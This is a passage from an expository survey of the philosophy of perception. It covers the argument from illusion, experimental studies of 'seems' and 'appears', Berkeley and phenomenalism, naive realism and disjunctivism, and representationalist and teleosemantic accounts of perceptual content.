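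A. D. Smith offered a reason for the extra premise. When a tomato looks black under coloured light, he argues, the shape someone sees belongs to something black. The tomato is not black, so the sense-datum has replaced it altogether. Gu objects that the sense-datum and the tomato might share a shape. If a green cloth covers one of ten tables in a hall, a visitor counting them by sight will still say that she sees ten. Gu is less satisfied with the example of the yellow film, because a person can usually tell that a film is there, whereas the woman under the lamp seems to see only a wall.

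The missing step also matters for premise 6. If the woman still sees the wall when it looks yellow, her illusion is no evidence that she stops seeing it when the light returns to normal. Even someone who accepts yellow sense-data in illusions has no reason to think that we always see the world indirectly, through sense-data.

### Experiments on "appears" and "seems"

Eugen Fischer, a philosopher, and Paul Engelhardt, a psychologist, have tried to explain why so many able philosophers found the argument convincing despite these gaps. They build on Austin's suggestion that misleading inferences from words lie behind it. Early versions of the argument moved straight from "the coin appears elliptical to her" to "she is not directly aware of the round coin". In everyday use, the first statement suggests that she thinks the coin is elliptical. If she does, she does not know that a round coin is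 there, and so is not aware of it in the usual sense of "aware". Philosophers who presented the argument intended "appears" to describe only her experience, but Fischer and Engelhardt believe that the everyday suggestion influenced their reasoning anyway.

Fischer, Engelhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental Ordinary Language Philosophy*, asked people to choose the more plausible of two short texts. One read, "The hill seemed quite steep. The rambler thought it was gentle." The other began "The hill was quite steep." If readers infer from "seemed" that the rambler thought the hill steep, they will find the first text contradictory. The participants were 73 English-speaking psychology students, 48 German philosophy students and 89 Japanese students. In texts about visible things, they preferred the version with "was" 64.3% of the time in English, 73.3% in German and 60.3% in Japanese,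 compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

Sytsma (2019) objected that the experimenters had told participants to answer quickly, whereas philosophers think about the argument for far longer. He also suggested that readers might take "the hill seemed steep" to express the opinion of the text's author, which would imply nothing about the rambler. When researchers asked 44 people to choose between the two readings, about 83% said that the hill seemed steep to the author.

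The two sides then worked together on *Inappropriate stereotypical inferences* (Fischer, Engelhardt and Sytsma, 2020). In the main study, 48 students read texts such as "The dress seemed blue. Hannah thought it was green" while a camera tracked their eyes, then rated the texts' plausibility from 1 to 5 with no time limit. They rated such texts lower when the verb was "seemed" or "appeared" than when it was "was", and spent longer rereading the verb and the adjective after it. The differences in rating were small, even in the second half of the session, where they were clearest: the averages there were 2.16 for "seemed", 2.10 for "appeared" and 2.37 for "was" (Fischer and Engelhardt, 2019, *The experimental relaunch of critical ordinary language philosophy*). "Looked" made no significant difference. A further 107 people rated how subjective the statements were, and their ratings did not fit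 Sytsma's alternative explanation.

Later experiments told readers in advance that appearances were misleading. In *Reasoning with Polysemes* (2024), Fischer, Engelhardt and colleagues used texts about ships far out at sea that looked small to a woman. Most people know that distant ships look smaller than they are, yet 175 participants found texts like this one more plausible when the viewer went on to believe the appearance than when she did not. The effect was less than half as large as when the setting gave no clue. *The role of context on the suppression of belief inferences from appearance* (2026) also used settings where appearances mislead. One of its experiments, with 48 people, found no such difference in the ratings. In another, with 99 people, those who scored higher on tests of reflection and self-control were more likely to find it plausible that the viewer was not taken in (a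 correlation of 0.27).

These results are good evidence that readers draw the inference from "seems" and "appears", and that it is hard to suppress. They are weaker evidence about why Price or Broad believed in sense-data. Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke (2019), in *Comment on 'Experimental Ordinary Language Philosophy'*, compare the argument with a riddle about a surgeon who refuses to operate on "my son", although the boy's father has just died. The puzzle disappears once people notice that they had assumed the surgeon was a man. The argument from illusion does not lose its force in the same way when someone learns about the word "appears". Price also asked readers to attend to the experience itself, and a disagreement about what an experience is like is not a disagreement about words. Fischer and colleagues hold that some inferences survive even when people know they are mistaken. If they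 are right, it is harder to tell whether a philosopher who remains convinced is misled by a word or is describing her experience correctly.

### From appearances to a world

Even if the argument from illusion fails, someone might believe in sense-data for other reasons, and would then have to explain how we can infer an external world from them. Locke noted that people born blind never get ideas of colour, and that he could put aside a memory of the sun but could not avoid the idea of it when he looked up at noon. He added that the senses support one another, since someone who sees a fire and doubts that it is real can also feel its heat. External objects would explain all this. Russell imagined seeing a cat in one corner of a room and later in another. If the cat were only a set of sense-data, it could not have crossed the room while he wasn't looking, and it would be odd for it to get hungry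 while unseen. The simplest explanation is that the cat exists even when he doesn't see it. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation.

Such reasoning works well against the idea that appearances come at random. Suppose the woman in the kitchen looks away from the tomato and back again 20 times, and sees it every time. If there is a lasting tomato, and each look has a 99% chance of showing it to her, the chance of this run is about 82%. If the tomato is equally likely to appear or not on each look, the chance is less than one in a million. But a computer programmed to imitate a kitchen would make the run exactly as likely as a real tomato would. Her observations therefore cannot favour the real tomato over the computer, or the reverse, and anyone who prefers the tomato hypothesis must argue for it on other grounds.

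Jonathan Vogel argued in 1990 that ordinary objects explain our experiences with fewer unexplained rules than a computer simulation would. In his example, the computer has a file for every object we believe in, and each file has the effects we attribute to the object. The files for a tomato and a cup each contain a location code. Two solid objects cannot be in the same place at the same time, and no special law is needed to explain why. But a computer could store the same location code in two files, so it needs an extra rule to prevent this. Laurence BonJour made a related point about a deceiving demon. Appearances change in an orderly way as we seem to move about, as if we were walking among solid objects. To keep this up, the demon would need something like a plan of such a world, which makes the deception more complicated than the world it imitates.

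Both arguments assume that a simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true, even when the hypothesis is about everything there is. Hume would have rejected the inference. He thought we learn that one kind of thing causes another by observing them together, and if indirect realism is true, nobody has observed an external object together with an appearance. Indirect realists can answer that physicists inferred the existence of electrons without observing one beside its effects. Even if the inference is sound, it supports less than we ordinarily believe about external objects. The cause of a red appearance does not have to be red, as long as it differs from the causes of other appearances in a way that explains why the appearances differ. Russell concluded that we know the relations among physical things much better than we know what the things are like in themselves.

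### Berkeley's attack

Berkeley agreed with Locke that we are immediately aware only of ideas, but thought Locke could not justify claims about anything beyond them. Locke had claimed that our ideas of shape resemble the shapes of bodies. Berkeley answered in his *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710) that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea". If we can perceive the originals that our ideas supposedly copy, they are themselves ideas, because ideas are all that we perceive. If we cannot, Locke is saying that a colour is like something invisible and that hardness is like something nobody could touch. In his private notebooks Berkeley added that the mind can compare only its own ideas.

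Our inability to compare ideas with external objects does not show that the two cannot be alike, since two stones on a planet nobody has visited may be alike although nobody has compared them. Berkeley had a stronger objection when he asked how something in the mind could share a shape with something outside it. Locke's successors can avoid that question by dropping the claim that ideas resemble objects. We could still learn about objects from ideas that vary with them, just as we can read the temperature from the height of a thermometer's column, although the column is not hot.

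Berkeley also argued that we cannot get past the veil of ideas. If we know that external bodies exist, we must know it by sense or by reason. We know only our ideas by sense. Reason would have to infer bodies from those ideas, but dreams and madness show that we can have ideas without bodies to cause them. Locke's followers also could not say how a body acts on a mind. An intelligent being that had the same sequence of sensations as we do, but in a world without bodies, would have every reason that we have to believe in bodies. This shows that our evidence does not entail that bodies exist, but an inference to the best explanation is not meant to be a proof. A detective can have excellent reason to think that a suspect is guilty, although someone else could have left the same clues.

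### Idealism and phenomenalism

Berkeley concluded that there are no material objects behind our ideas. A tomato is a collection of ideas (a red look, a round feel, a taste), and to exist is to be perceived or to perceive. He thought this removed the grounds for scepticism, including the comparison argument. He could still distinguish reality from dreams. We cannot choose what we see when we open our eyes, so Berkeley argued that some other mind must cause these ideas. He took it to be God, who produces them in the regular order that we call the laws of nature. A person who looks at an oar in water has a real idea of something bent, and her only mistake would be to expect it to feel bent. When nobody is in the kitchen, the tomato continues to exist because God perceives it.

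An idealist who does without God has trouble explaining why our ideas are ordered and how things exist when nobody is looking at them. It is also unclear how you and I can see the same tomato if my ideas are in my mind and yours are in yours. Russell thought that Berkeley had misled himself with the word "idea", which can mean either the act of perceiving or the thing perceived. The act is certainly in the mind, but it does not follow that the thing is. Howard Robinson, whose Phenomenal Principle once supported indirect realism, is now one of idealism's few contemporary defenders.

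Phenomenalists tried to keep the advantages of Berkeley's idealism without his God. John Stuart Mill described matter in 1865 as a "permanent possibility of sensation". On this view, "There is a tomato in the closed larder" means that anyone who opened the door and looked would have certain experiences. In the twentieth century, Ayer and others hoped to translate every statement about physical objects into statements about actual and possible sense-data. Roderick Chisholm explained in 1948 why the translation fails. "There is a tomato in the larder" does not imply that someone who looks will have a red sense-datum, because the light might be blue or she might be colour-blind. The phenomenalist has to add that the light is normal and her eyes are healthy, but lights and eyes are physical objects, so statements about them need translating too.

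Phenomenalists also have trouble explaining what makes statements about possible experiences true. A realist can say that someone who opened the larder would see a tomato because there is one there. The phenomenalist must treat it as a basic fact that she would see one. Suppose a beam rots inside a wall that nobody has opened, and the house collapses. On the phenomenalist's account, the rotting consists only of experiences that people could have had but didn't, yet it caused a collapse that people could see. Phenomenalism also does not make things mind-independent in the sense that most people intend, because it defines a tomato's existence in terms of what minds would experience.

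### Barriers, media and the theory of ideas

Indirect realists can resist Berkeley's choice between a world made of ideas and no knowledge of the world, because something that stands between us and an object need not hide it. A viewer who watches a live football match on television sees it by seeing a screen, and can still know the score. Jackson pointed out that we see most objects by seeing part of their surfaces. We see a tomato by seeing the side that faces us, and nobody concludes that this side prevents us from seeing the tomato.

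Critics answer that the viewer could go to the stadium, whereas nobody can ever see past a sense-datum. This is a real difference, but direct realists face scepticism too, since someone who sees a chair may be unable to tell that she isn't hallucinating one. The television comparison is less helpful in explaining how we can think about the world at all. People who watch matches on television know what a stadium is, and many have been to one. If we have only ever been aware of sense-data, it seems we can think of a tomato only as whatever causes certain appearances, which leaves out most of what we believe about tomatoes.

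Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, accepted Berkeley's whole system until Hume's sceptical conclusions made him re-examine an assumption that Descartes, Locke, Berkeley and Hume shared, that the mind perceives only its own ideas. Scepticism, he wrote, was "inlaid in it, and reared along with it". Reid agreed with Berkeley that sensations are nothing like bodies. When someone presses a hand against a table, the feeling in the hand does not resemble the table's hardness. Yet people understand hardness, so they must be able to think of things that do not resemble their sensations. Reid held that the sensation is a sign that makes us think of the hard table and believe in it at once, without reasoning, while we barely notice the sensation itself.

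Reid also answered an argument of Hume's that is close to the argument from illusion. A table seems to shrink as we walk away from it, but the real table stays the same size, so Hume concluded that we see only an image. Reid replied that a real table must take up less of our view as we move away, and that we can calculate by how much using geometry. If the table did not seem to shrink, we would have reason to suspect that it was not real. The same reply works for the tilted penny, and the white wall under a yellow lamp looks much as a white wall should in that light. The reply does not work for a hallucination, because there is no real object whose appearance it could explain.

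## Naive realism: the world as part of experience

Naive realists agree with Reid that people see tables and tomatoes without first perceiving something in their own minds. They add that the things people see are parts of their experiences. Suppose a woman looks out of her window at a churchyard. On this view, her experience is a relation between her and the churchyard, and she could not have had that very experience if the churchyard had not been there. French and Phillips (2023), in *Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science*, compare such an experience with a crash in which a car hits a wall. The car and the wall are both parts of the crash, which could not have happened without them.

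The churchyard also helps determine the phenomenal character of the experience. M. G. F. Martin, a leading defender of the view, writes that the things we see "shape the contours of the subject's conscious experience". The woman's experience is of grey, upright gravestones because such gravestones are part of it, and she needs no mental picture of them. John Campbell similarly holds that the layout of a room constitutes what it is like to look around it. Bill Brewer and William Fish have written books defending versions of the view.

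The same churchyard looks different from the gate and from the window, so Campbell treats seeing as a relation between a person, an object and the person's standpoint. French and Phillips add that conditions such as the light matter too. Naive realists also accept the full scientific account of light, retinas and the visual cortex. They take it to explain how the woman comes to be related to the churchyard, and offer their own theory as an account of what that relation is.

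### The attractions of the view

When the woman tries to attend to what her experience is like, she ends up attending to gravestones and grass. The churchyard seems to be there in front of her, and would still seem so even if someone convinced her she was hallucinating. Martin thinks naive realism best describes how experience seems to us.

Representationalists can say that her experience represents a churchyard as being there, and that people are built to take such representations at face value. Martin used imagination to decide between the two theories, arguing that to visualise an apple is to imagine seeing one. If seeing an apple consists in representing one, perhaps falsely, then when someone visualises an apple, her image should leave open whether there is an apple in the imagined scene, but it doesn't seem to. Naive realism predicts this, because the experience she imagines includes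 an apple.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) reports two objections to Martin's argument. Paul Noordhof and Tyler Burge doubt that someone who visualises an apple must be imagining an experience, since she may only have meant to imagine the apple. Burge also suggests that the image may leave open whether an apple is there, and that this is determined by what she supposes as she imagines it. Martin's argument depends on a fine judgement about what visualising is like, and there is no obvious way to resolve disagreements about that judgement.

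Campbell's argument concerns how we think about particular things. Suppose you and I are at a party and you ask me about "that woman". Even if I could reliably guess what she is wearing and drinking, I would not know whom you meant until I could pick her out by sight. Campbell concludes that conscious seeing gives us the thing itself, not just a list of the effects it might have. If he is right, naive realists can explain how we are able to think about particular things, which indirect realists find hard to do. A representationalist can answer that my experience represents that particular woman. Campbell replies that this takes for granted the ability he wants to explain, since representing her is already a way of having her in mind. His example makes it plausible that I need to see her consciously. It is less clear that she must be part of my experience, because a theory on which I simply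 see her directly might explain my thought equally well.

Other philosophers value naive realism because it seems to help explain how perception gives us knowledge of the world. If the churchyard is part of the woman's experience, she seems to have better evidence that there is a churchyard than someone who is hallucinating one.

### What people believe about seeing

Hume called something like naive realism "the universal and primary opinion of all men", but he thought it was mistaken. Many later philosophers have assumed that anyone who rejects direct realism must explain why common sense went wrong.

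Surveys give this assumption little support. In *Direct or Indirect Realism?*, Allen, Fischer and Engelhardt (2026) build on their 2023 survey, in which 100 people with little or no training in philosophy, psychology or natural science rated their agreement with statements about vision. One statement was that someone who looks at a tower sees only the tower and no image of it. Another was that someone who looks at a star sees an image that the star causes. At least 40% endorsed direct realism, at least 40% endorsed indirect realism, and more than 20% endorsed both. About 70% accepted drawings in which the viewer sees an image of an apple inside the head.

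To check whether people were inventing their answers on the spot, the researchers gave 93 people a new version of the questionnaire twice. The two sets of answers correlated at between 0.60 and 0.75, which suggests that the answers reflect fairly stable beliefs.

We learn even less from the surveys about naive realism in particular, since someone who believes that we see only the tower could also be a representationalist. Everyday use of the word "see" doesn't help naive realists much either. Allen and colleagues asked 59 people about John, who lies awake in an otherwise empty room and vividly hallucinates a tiger. About two thirds agreed that John "sees" a tiger, and people who leaned towards direct realism said so about as often as those who leaned towards indirect realism.

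Martin can reasonably reply that he was describing how experience seems when we reflect on it, and that people may misdescribe this in a questionnaire. But then his case has to rest on introspection, and he can't also claim that common sense supports it.

### White chalk in red light

White chalk looks red under red light, which poses a problem for naive realism. If the chalk itself fixes what the experience is like, it seems that it should look white. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunctivism* sets out Brewer's answer. The chalk is still the constituent of the experience, and to say that it looks red is to say that it resembles, in ways that matter to vision, the red objects that parents show children in ordinary light to teach them the word "red". Under red light the chalk reflects light like the light those objects reflect, so someone might understandably take it to be red.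 On this account, the chalk can look red even if nothing red exists in the room or in the mind.

French and Phillips answer a more general version of the problem. They hold that what an experience is like depends on both its objects and the way the perceiver is acquainted with them. Suppose that a red car looks red in daylight and orange under a street lamp. If what an experience is like depended only on its objects, the two experiences would have to be alike. On their view, the experiences can differ because the perceiver is acquainted with the same car in two different ways.

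Some illusions fit Brewer's account less easily. Someone who stares at a green square and then looks at a white wall will see a pinkish patch, although the light from that part of the wall is no more like the light from pink things than it was before. French and Phillips could say that the person's tired eyes are part of how they are acquainted with the wall. But a naive realist who attributes more to the perceiver's state leaves the object itself a smaller role in what the experience is like.

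Naive realists could instead treat illusions as they treat hallucinations, but A. D. Smith pointed out that we would then hardly ever be directly aware of things, since they rarely look exactly as they are. The exceptions would be when we happened to see them from a favourable position.

### From hallucination to seeing

A hallucination offers naive realists no object to appeal to, and the argument from hallucination uses this to attack their account of seeing.

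1. A woman could have a hallucination of a churchyard that she could not tell from seeing one.
2. No churchyard is a constituent of this hallucination.
3. The hallucination is fundamentally the same kind of event as the experience of seeing a churchyard that it matches.
4. Events that are fundamentally of the same kind have the same kinds of constituents.
5. So no churchyard is a constituent of the experience of seeing one.

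A few naive realists dispute the claims about hallucination in steps 1 and 2. Most accept them and reject step 3, the common kind claim, which extends the conclusion about hallucination to seeing. This makes them disjunctivists. They can agree that seeing and hallucinating a churchyard have much in common, since both are experiences and both may lead the woman to believe that there is a churchyard outside. But they deny that the two events are of the same fundamental kind, which Martin explains as the most specific answer to the question of what an event is. When she looks out of the window, the most specific answer is that the event is a case of seeing a churchyard, and no hallucination is a case of seeing one.

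The name "disjunctivism" comes from J. M. Hinton, who in 1967 considered sentences such as "I seem to see a flash of light". He suggested that this sentence means only that either I see a flash of light or I am having an illusion of one. An "either-or" statement like this is a disjunction, and it can be true in two quite different ways. On this reading, the sentence does not report an inner event that occurs whether or not there is a flash.

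Paul Snowdon, a later disjunctivist, noticed a gap in Hinton's reasoning. "She wrote down either 2 or an odd prime number" is also a disjunction, but it is equivalent to "She wrote down a prime number", which names a single kind of thing. So even if we can paraphrase a report of experience as a disjunction, the two cases may still belong to a single kind. But Hinton did show that our ordinary talk about experience doesn't commit us to the common kind claim.

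Snowdon used disjunctivism against an argument of H. P. Grice's. In Grice's example, a neuroscientist stimulates a man's brain so that he seems to see a clock, and there happens to be a clock in front of him. The man does not see the clock, and Grice explained this by saying that the clock does not cause his experience. He concluded that our concept of seeing includes the idea that the things we see cause our experiences. Snowdon objected that this treats seeing as an experience whose nature is independent of the object, with a cause added, and that a person can understand the word "see" without accepting that picture.

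John McDowell's version, published in 1982, concerns knowledge. When it appears to someone that there is a churchyard, either this is a mere appearance or she is perceiving the fact that there is one. McDowell held that her evidence can differ between the two cases even if she cannot tell them apart.

Many people accept step 3 because the two experiences would seem exactly alike. Austin's example of a bar of soap that looks just like a lemon shows that things can be very different even if nobody can tell them apart by looking. Defenders of the common kind claim reply that soap can look like a lemon without being one, but it is hard to see how an experience could seem to have a certain phenomenal character without having it.

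French and Phillips answer that we may be unable to tell two states apart while in one of them but able to while in the other. A dreamer may be unable to tell that she is not awake, but it does not follow that someone who is awake can't tell that she is not dreaming. Martin adds that to infer that the hallucination has the same qualities as seeing, his opponents must assume that a careful person could always notice if one of these qualities were missing, which credits people with remarkable insight into their own minds.

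### Same brain activity, same experience?

Howard Robinson's argument for the common kind claim relies on the causes of experience rather than on what the woman can tell. It seems possible in principle to produce in her brain exactly the activity that occurs when she sees the churchyard, with no churchyard there. If the same immediate cause always has the same effect, her experience will be of the same kind in both cases.

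Martin replies that when the woman sees the churchyard, it is both a cause of the activity in her brain and a constituent of her experience. The activity alone is therefore not enough to produce that experience, just as a car travelling at speed is not enough to produce a crash with a wall. Similarly, in an example adapted from Fred Dretske, if forgers used the machine that prints genuine banknotes, their notes would still be counterfeit.

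What an experience is like does not seem to depend on its history in the way that a banknote's being genuine does. Smith thinks it beyond serious question that the same brain activity must yield the same sensory character. Naive realists who think that the churchyard helps to fix that character have to deny this causal principle. Neither side can easily persuade the other with the argument in this form, because the principle is close to what they disagree about.

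Martin and Mark Johnston both discussed a better argument in 2004, which starts from hallucination and reasons back to seeing. A hallucination does not need a churchyard as a constituent, so the right brain activity is enough to produce it. The same activity occurs when the woman sees the churchyard, so whatever event it produces during the hallucination must also occur when she sees. Naive realists can hold that seeing involves something more, but they can't deny that it involves this event. The example of the forgers' machine supports this argument, because printing is enough to make a piece of paper with a certain pattern on it, and a genuine banknote is also a piece of paper with that pattern.

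One could reply that a hallucination also requires that no churchyard be suitably present. Robinson found this mysterious. If the activity is enough to produce a mental image when there is no churchyard, it is hard to see how a churchyard some distance away could prevent the same activity from doing so.

The shared event causes trouble for naive realists because it threatens to make the churchyard unnecessary for explaining the woman's experience, belief and action when she sees it. Suppose that the event explains why things seem to the hallucinating woman as they do, why she believes that there is a churchyard outside and why she sets off towards the gate. The same event occurs when she sees the churchyard, so it should explain all of this in that case too. Philosophers say that the event "screens off" the churchyard from the explanation. Naive realists made the churchyard a constituent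 of her experience to explain what seeing it is like, but the shared event would explain that without the churchyard.

### Martin's account of hallucination

Martin's solution was to say almost nothing positive about hallucinations that have the same immediate causes as seeing. In his view, what it is like to hallucinate a churchyard in this way consists entirely in the hallucination being indiscriminable from seeing one. That is, it is impossible to know through reflection alone that it is not a case of seeing a churchyard.

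Seeing a churchyard trivially has this property too, so the two events still share something. Martin argues that the property does not screen off the churchyard, because its power to explain depends on that of seeing. If James shrieks while hallucinating a spider, we can explain this by saying that he could not tell his situation from seeing a spider, but only because seeing spiders makes him shriek. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Martin's comparison with unattended bags at an airport. Any unattended bag sets off a security alert, and most are harmless. Bombs are still relevant to the alerts, since unattended bags matter only because some of them contain bombs.

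The comparison shows that a shared property need not make a special one redundant, but it is less clear that hallucinations work the same way as the bags. Security staff respond to unattended bags because they know about bombs. A hallucinated spider seems frightening because of what the hallucination is like, and Martin's critics want to know what that is.

Susanna Siegel raised the case of a dog that hallucinates a tomato. The dog cannot reflect on its experiences, so it cannot know through reflection that it is not seeing a tomato. But it can't know through reflection that it is not seeing a cucumber either, and Martin's account seems unable to say why the dog is hallucinating one and not the other. Martin answered that he was not talking about what a particular creature can find out, just as we can call something invisible because sight could not detect it, whoever was looking. Siegel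 replied that we then have to say which of the dog's states we are asking about. We can't identify it by its positive features, because Martin says it has none that we could cite. We also can't identify it as the state that is indiscriminable from seeing a tomato, since that is what we were trying to explain.

Katalin Farkas asked what makes a hallucination match one perception and not another. A hallucination of a teacup is not a perception of a teacup, but neither are countless other events, so this doesn't explain the match. The natural answer is that a hallucination and its matching perception have the same phenomenal character, but Martin rejects this. Farkas examined several other answers and concluded that none works.

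Scott Sturgeon objected to the phrase "through reflection". If a doctor tells the woman that she is hallucinating, she knows that she is not seeing a churchyard, so Martin does not count knowledge that depends on what other people have told her. According to Sturgeon, he must also exclude her background beliefs, because she might use them to work out that she is hallucinating. But a hallucination of a churchyard is discriminable from seeing a beach, a bus or many other things, so Martin needs her to be able to know through reflection that she is not seeing them. Sturgeon argued that she could know this only by drawing on her background beliefs.

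He also raised what may be the hardest problem for Martin, which is that a person can learn from a hallucination what it is like to see something. Johnston made the related point that she could become acquainted with a colour by hallucinating it. Saying only that she could not tell hallucinating from seeing does not explain how she learned this from hallucinating.

Martin attributes some of these objections to a mistaken picture of introspection, in which the woman inspects her experience much as she might inspect a gravestone. On that picture, two experiences she could not tell apart would have to share some feature that she was detecting. He holds instead that her perspective on her experience is the same as her perspective on the world. If she could not tell by reflection that there is no churchyard before her, then there is already something it is like for her. This helps answer the charge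 that his account leaves out consciousness, but Sturgeon's question about what the woman learns remains.

Fish defines hallucination by its effects. A state counts as a hallucination of a spider if it is not a perception of one but leads to the beliefs or behaviour that seeing a spider would have produced. On this account, a hallucination may have no phenomenal character at all, which many people will find hard to believe. Siegel objected that a sick and listless animal might hallucinate without doing anything.

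Johnston says more about what hallucination is. When the woman sees the churchyard, she is aware of an arrangement of colours and shapes that real things have, and when she hallucinates, she is aware of a similar arrangement that nothing in front of her has. This explains what she could learn from a hallucination, but the screening-off problem returns, because the brain activity that makes her aware of the arrangement also occurs when she sees.

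Some recent writers concede more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ori Beck in 2019 and Farid Masrour in 2023 and 2025 defended views on which seeing is a basic relation to mind-independent things, even though a hallucination can have the same phenomenal character as seeing. They don't have to explain how a hallucination could seem to have a character that it lacks. But if the woman could have an experience just like this without a churchyard, what the experience is like no longer gives her much reason to think that the churchyard is part of it. Defenders of these views have to rely on other arguments, such as Campbell's.

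### Burge's objection from vision science

Tyler Burge thinks that vision science has already refuted disjunctivism, which he compared in 2005 with Hegel's claim that there are seven planets. Vision scientists start from proximal stimulation, the pattern of light that reaches the retina. In Burge's view, they assume that this pattern, together with the state of the perceiver, determines by law what kind of perceptual state she will be in. A churchyard, a perfect replica of one, and a device that stimulated her eyes in the right way could all produce the same pattern, and her perceptual state would then be of the same kind each time. Burge adds that scientists classify such states by what they represent, since the visual system has to estimate which scene produced the pattern.

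French and Phillips accept all of this science but deny that it conflicts with naive realism. They distinguish the representational states in the visual system from seeing in the ordinary sense, which is conscious and requires an object. The same states could occur in both seeing and hallucination, even though hallucinating is not seeing. Similarly, a statue consists of a lump of clay but is not identical with it, because squashing the clay into a ball would destroy the statue but not the lump.

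Campbell compares vision to looking through a medium that can be as clear as glass but is so unstable that it needs constant adjustment to stay clear. The adjustment depends on the details of the scene, and the brain's calculations would be part of it. When all goes well, the woman sees the churchyard through the medium and does not see the adjustments. People sometimes think of vision instead as a television screen, on which a picture appears whether or not the scene is real.

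Burge regards the distinction as an evasion, because psychologists set out to explain perception as people ordinarily understand it. French and Phillips reply that psychologists can explain how seeing comes about without identifying seeing with the states they describe. They also point out that Burge does not offer his account of those states as a theory of conscious experience. This is a good answer to the charge that naive realism contradicts vision science, but it does not show that vision scientists need naive realism. If the representational states occur in both seeing and hallucination, and explain what the woman believes and where she walks, naive realists still have to say what her relation to the churchyard adds to the explanation.

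### Contact without a guarantee

If naive realism is true, the churchyard itself is part of the woman's experience, although she sees it only from one side and in a certain light. She can think about it without describing it as the hidden cause of something in her mind. Its colours can be part of her experience too only if they belong to the gravestones and the grass, and Adam Pautz argues that the empirical science of colour counts against this.

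Naive realism still gives the woman no way to tell seeing the churchyard from hallucinating it, and Crispin Wright has argued that the traditional sceptic needs nothing more. The sceptic can grant that she may be seeing the churchyard and still ask what entitles her to believe that she is. McDowell replies that he meant only to remove one support from the sceptic's argument, the assumption that the evidence of someone who sees can never be better than that of someone who hallucinates, and not to prove that we are not deceived. If he succeeds, the sceptic can't use the claim that a hallucination would have provided the same evidence to argue that knowledge of the churchyard is impossible.

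People drawn to direct realism seem to feel somewhat safer from scepticism than the view justifies. Allen and colleagues asked the 59 people who had judged the case of John's tiger how confident they were that they could rule out being brains in vats. Participants who agreed more strongly that we see objects and not images were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.27), while those who agreed more strongly that experience justifies beliefs only about how things appear were less confident (−0.44). But even if direct realism is true, a brain moved into a vat overnight would still remember believing it and could feel just as confident.

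## Representationalism: experience as something that can be accurate or inaccurate

Naive realists find it hard to say what seeing a churchyard has in common with hallucinating one. Representationalists answer that both experiences represent a churchyard as being there. French and Phillips compared an experience with a crash, which has the wall as one of its parts. For representationalists a map is a better comparison, since a map of a village has no houses in it. A map that shows a bridge at a bend in the river is accurate if and only if there is a bridge there, and anyone who can read the map knows this before finding out whether it is accurate. The woman's experience at her window also has accuracy conditions, since it is accurate only if there are grey, upright gravestones in front of her. Philosophers call the way an experience represents things its content.

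When a peculiar lamp makes a white wall look yellow to a woman, her experience inaccurately represents the wall as yellow. Nothing has to be yellow for this to happen, just as someone can report a fire when there isn't one. Representationalists therefore reject the Phenomenal Principle and the argument for sense-data that depends on it. They treat a hallucination as a representation of something that is not there.

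Representationalists accept the common kind claim, so they agree that even when the woman sees a churchyard, it is not a constituent of her experience. They can still say that she sees it directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on this view she does so if her experience represents the churchyard without first representing something more immediate, and if the churchyard causes the experience in the right way. In Grice's example, a man seems to see a clock because a neuroscientist is stimulating his brain. His experience meets only the first condition.

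### From belief to transparency

Anscombe's comparison of seeing with worshipping suggested that an experience can be of something that does not exist. David Armstrong in 1968 and George Pitcher in 1970 proposed that this is possible because to perceive is to acquire a belief about one's surroundings, and beliefs can be false. The Müller-Lyer illusion was a problem for this view, because someone who has measured the two lines still sees them as unequal, and so would have to believe both that they are equal and that they are unequal. Armstrong retreated to calling perception a "potential belief". Most later representationalists think that an experience is a distinct kind of representation, which usually leads to a belief but is not one.

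Gilbert Harman gave the view its best-known argument in 1990. He asked his readers to look at a tree and try to attend to features of their experience, and predicted that they would find only features of the tree. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience. Someone looking at a landscape painting can attend to the paint as well as to the hills. If experiences were made of what Harman called "mental paint", people should be able to notice that too. Michael Tye, Fred Dretske and Alex Byrne went further and held that two experiences cannot differ in phenomenal character unless they differ in how they represent the world. Ned Block and Christopher Peacocke thought that experiences represent things but also contain mental paint.

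Naive realists also start from transparency, so it does not favour representationalism over their view when perception is accurate. The representationalist's advantage comes from hallucination, where a person can seem to find greyness in front of her although nothing there is grey. Byrne (2023), in *Papineau on Sensory Experience*, defends the view that someone can be aware of a colour without being aware of anything that has it. Whether that makes sense is one of the main questions in his dispute with David Papineau, described below.

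### Why an experience represents one thing and not another

A map represents a bridge because a mapmaker meant it to, but nobody decides what a state of the visual system represents. One suggestion is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever reliably causes it. Hill (2022), in *Perceptual Experience*, explains why carrying information is not enough. When someone sees an apple tree, the tree causes an image on her retina, which in turn causes a state further along in her visual system. That state carries information about the retinal image as well as the tree, but she sees only the tree. The suggestion also fails to explain how an experience can be inaccurate, since information cannot be false.

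Hill's remedy is teleosemantics, the view that a perceptual state represents a property only if the state has the biological function of carrying information about it. Kidneys have the function of removing waste from the blood even when they fail to do so. Similarly, a state whose function is to indicate yellow things can occur when nothing yellow is present, which makes misrepresentation possible.

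Ruth Millikan pointed out that beavers slap their tails on the water to signal danger, although there is often no danger. Hill replies that a slap carries information about danger as long as danger is more likely when a beaver slaps its tail than it would otherwise be. Suppose there is danger in 1% of all minutes but in 20% of the minutes when a beaver slaps its tail. The slap then carries information about danger, even though 80% of slaps are false alarms.

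The frog is a harder case. Certain activity occurs in its visual system whenever something small and black moves across its view, and it will snap at a painted pellet on a thread. If this activity represents food, the frog has misperceived the pellet. If it represents a small, black, moving thing, the frog has perceived the pellet accurately and was merely unlucky. Millikan and Jerry Fodor disagreed about which it represents. Hill thinks it represents both, because small, black, moving things trigger it and because it evolved by leading frogs to food. On this account, the frog's perception of the pellet is accurate in one respect and inaccurate in another, so knowing what its eyes evolved to do does not give a single answer to whether it sees things as they are.

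Tyler Burge denies that representation reduces to information or biological function. In *Perception* (2014), he argues that perceptual states by their nature have accuracy conditions. *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012) adds that, for Burge, perceptual psychologists need the notion of accuracy conditions in their explanations and cannot replace it with that of reliable causes. One reason to distinguish function from accuracy is that they can conflict. A beaver that often flees when there is no danger may outlive one that waits to be sure.

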